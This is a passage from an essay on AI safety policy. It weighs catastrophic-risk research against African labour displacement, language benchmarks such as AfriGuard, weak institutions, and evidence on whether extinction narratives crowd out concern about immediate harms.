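Leaving job losses to economic policy assumes that the country whose firms automate the work also looks after the people who lose it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and that outsourcing brings about $200 million into Ghana's economy. If an American bank replaces a Nairobi call centre with a chatbot, the savings go to the bank and its customers. Kenya's labour ministry has to deal with the unemployed workers but can't tax those savings. Economic policy could handle that only if rich countries agreed to share the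 gains, and neither the companies' safety policies nor the summit declarations commit them to do so.

Safety teams test what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it. If they shared results on tasks such as bookkeeping or customer service with labour ministries, the ministries would get some warning of possible job losses. This would take little extra work and wouldn't require anyone to give up work on catastrophe, but a few months' notice would not replace workers' lost wages.

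### Who else would step in

Losses that fall outside the safety field are less serious where other institutions are strong, but in much of Africa those institutions are not strong. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* uses the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assessed 41 African countries for three kinds of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI: government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government. Only 11 of the countries (26.8%) had evidence of any of the three, and only Kenya had evidence of all three.

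The figure is out of date because the index covers November 2021 to November 2023, when the first national safety institutes were only just being set up. South Africa published a draft AI policy framework in 2024 that calls for ways to identify and reduce AI risks. Kenya has since joined the international network of safety institutes and took part in the test of Swahili. The index may also have missed some work because researchers couldn't find documents about it. Even so, Africa had no safety institute of its own when the agenda appeared in 2025.

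A lack of money and equipment is a large part of the problem. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African groups to run the automated tests that safety institutes elsewhere rely on. Of the continent's 54 countries, 36 have laws protecting personal data and 39 have laws on cybercrime, but enforcement is weak. A Ghanaian who loses money to a cloned voice may find that no one enforces the law meant to protect her.

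The agenda proposes an African safety institute, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum, and legal protection for the people most exposed to economic harm. It also proposes benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, as part of a system to detect fakes and organised disinformation early. AfriGuard, co-authored by the agenda's first author, Samuel Segun, is a step towards those benchmarks and covers ten languages. The Lacuna Fund and Google.org funded it, so at least some of this work has found support outside the big funders of catastrophe research.

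### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits.

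Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story about runaway machines makes readers forget about biased hiring software.

Experiments that measure how headlines change public worry about AI don't show whether concern about extinction draws government money away from other harms. A person can start worrying about extinction without giving up any other worry, but a government can't spend the same £10 million on both bioweapons tests and audits of welfare software. A minister may also hear about catastrophe from company executives for years and have time for only one AI bill, and reading a few headlines doesn't reproduce those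 conditions. To test whether officials neglect other harms, researchers would need to study their decisions instead of the public's answers.

There is little evidence on whether safety research draws money and staff away from ethics. Ethics held a fairly steady share of conference papers while safety research grew, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of researchers to safety. But ethics' share fell at the technical conferences, and a paper count can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if fewer students had gone into safety. The growth in full-time safety staff is also inconclusive without data on how many of the newcomers would otherwise have worked on discrimination and how many would have been ordinary software engineers.

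Records showing that donors had cut grants for fairness research to pay for catastrophe research would be clearer evidence of a real loss, but I know of no study that traces grants in this way.

Crowding out is easiest to see in an institution that changes its priorities without adding staff. Britain's AI institute is an example, but it seems to have dropped bias as a priority more because of security and economic policy than fear of human extinction.

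### What moving people would cost

Moving effort away from catastrophic risks would also leave gaps in protection. If AISI's hacking team had spent its time on language tests instead, the British government would have had to rely on developers and their contractors to learn how quickly models were getting better at hacking, and defenders would have had less warning. Little conference research covers the most dangerous abilities, so losing even a few of the people who do it could matter.

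The loss from moving a researcher from work on loss of control to work on medical translation depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is disputed. Someone who counts only people alive today and puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would see almost no loss, while someone who puts it at 5% may see a large one.

Covering more languages and dialects would require few researchers to change fields. Dahir worked alone to measure the Somali gap, using models that run on an ordinary Apple computer. AfriGuard had 23 authors and 30 named annotators and translators, three for each language. At that rate, the 25 languages in the African agenda would need about 75 annotators and translators. Most would be speakers of languages such as Twi or Oromo who would not otherwise be studying deception in neural networks. The researchers best placed to use their work already train models to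 refuse requests, and they could add Hausa examples to a training set without abandoning their current work. Alignment training alone accounts for 398 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers.

Covering thousands of languages this way would be expensive, and someone would still have to choose which to cover first. Serious work on job loss would cost even more, because a safety institute would have to hire economists out of the budget that now pays for tests of weapons and hacking risks.
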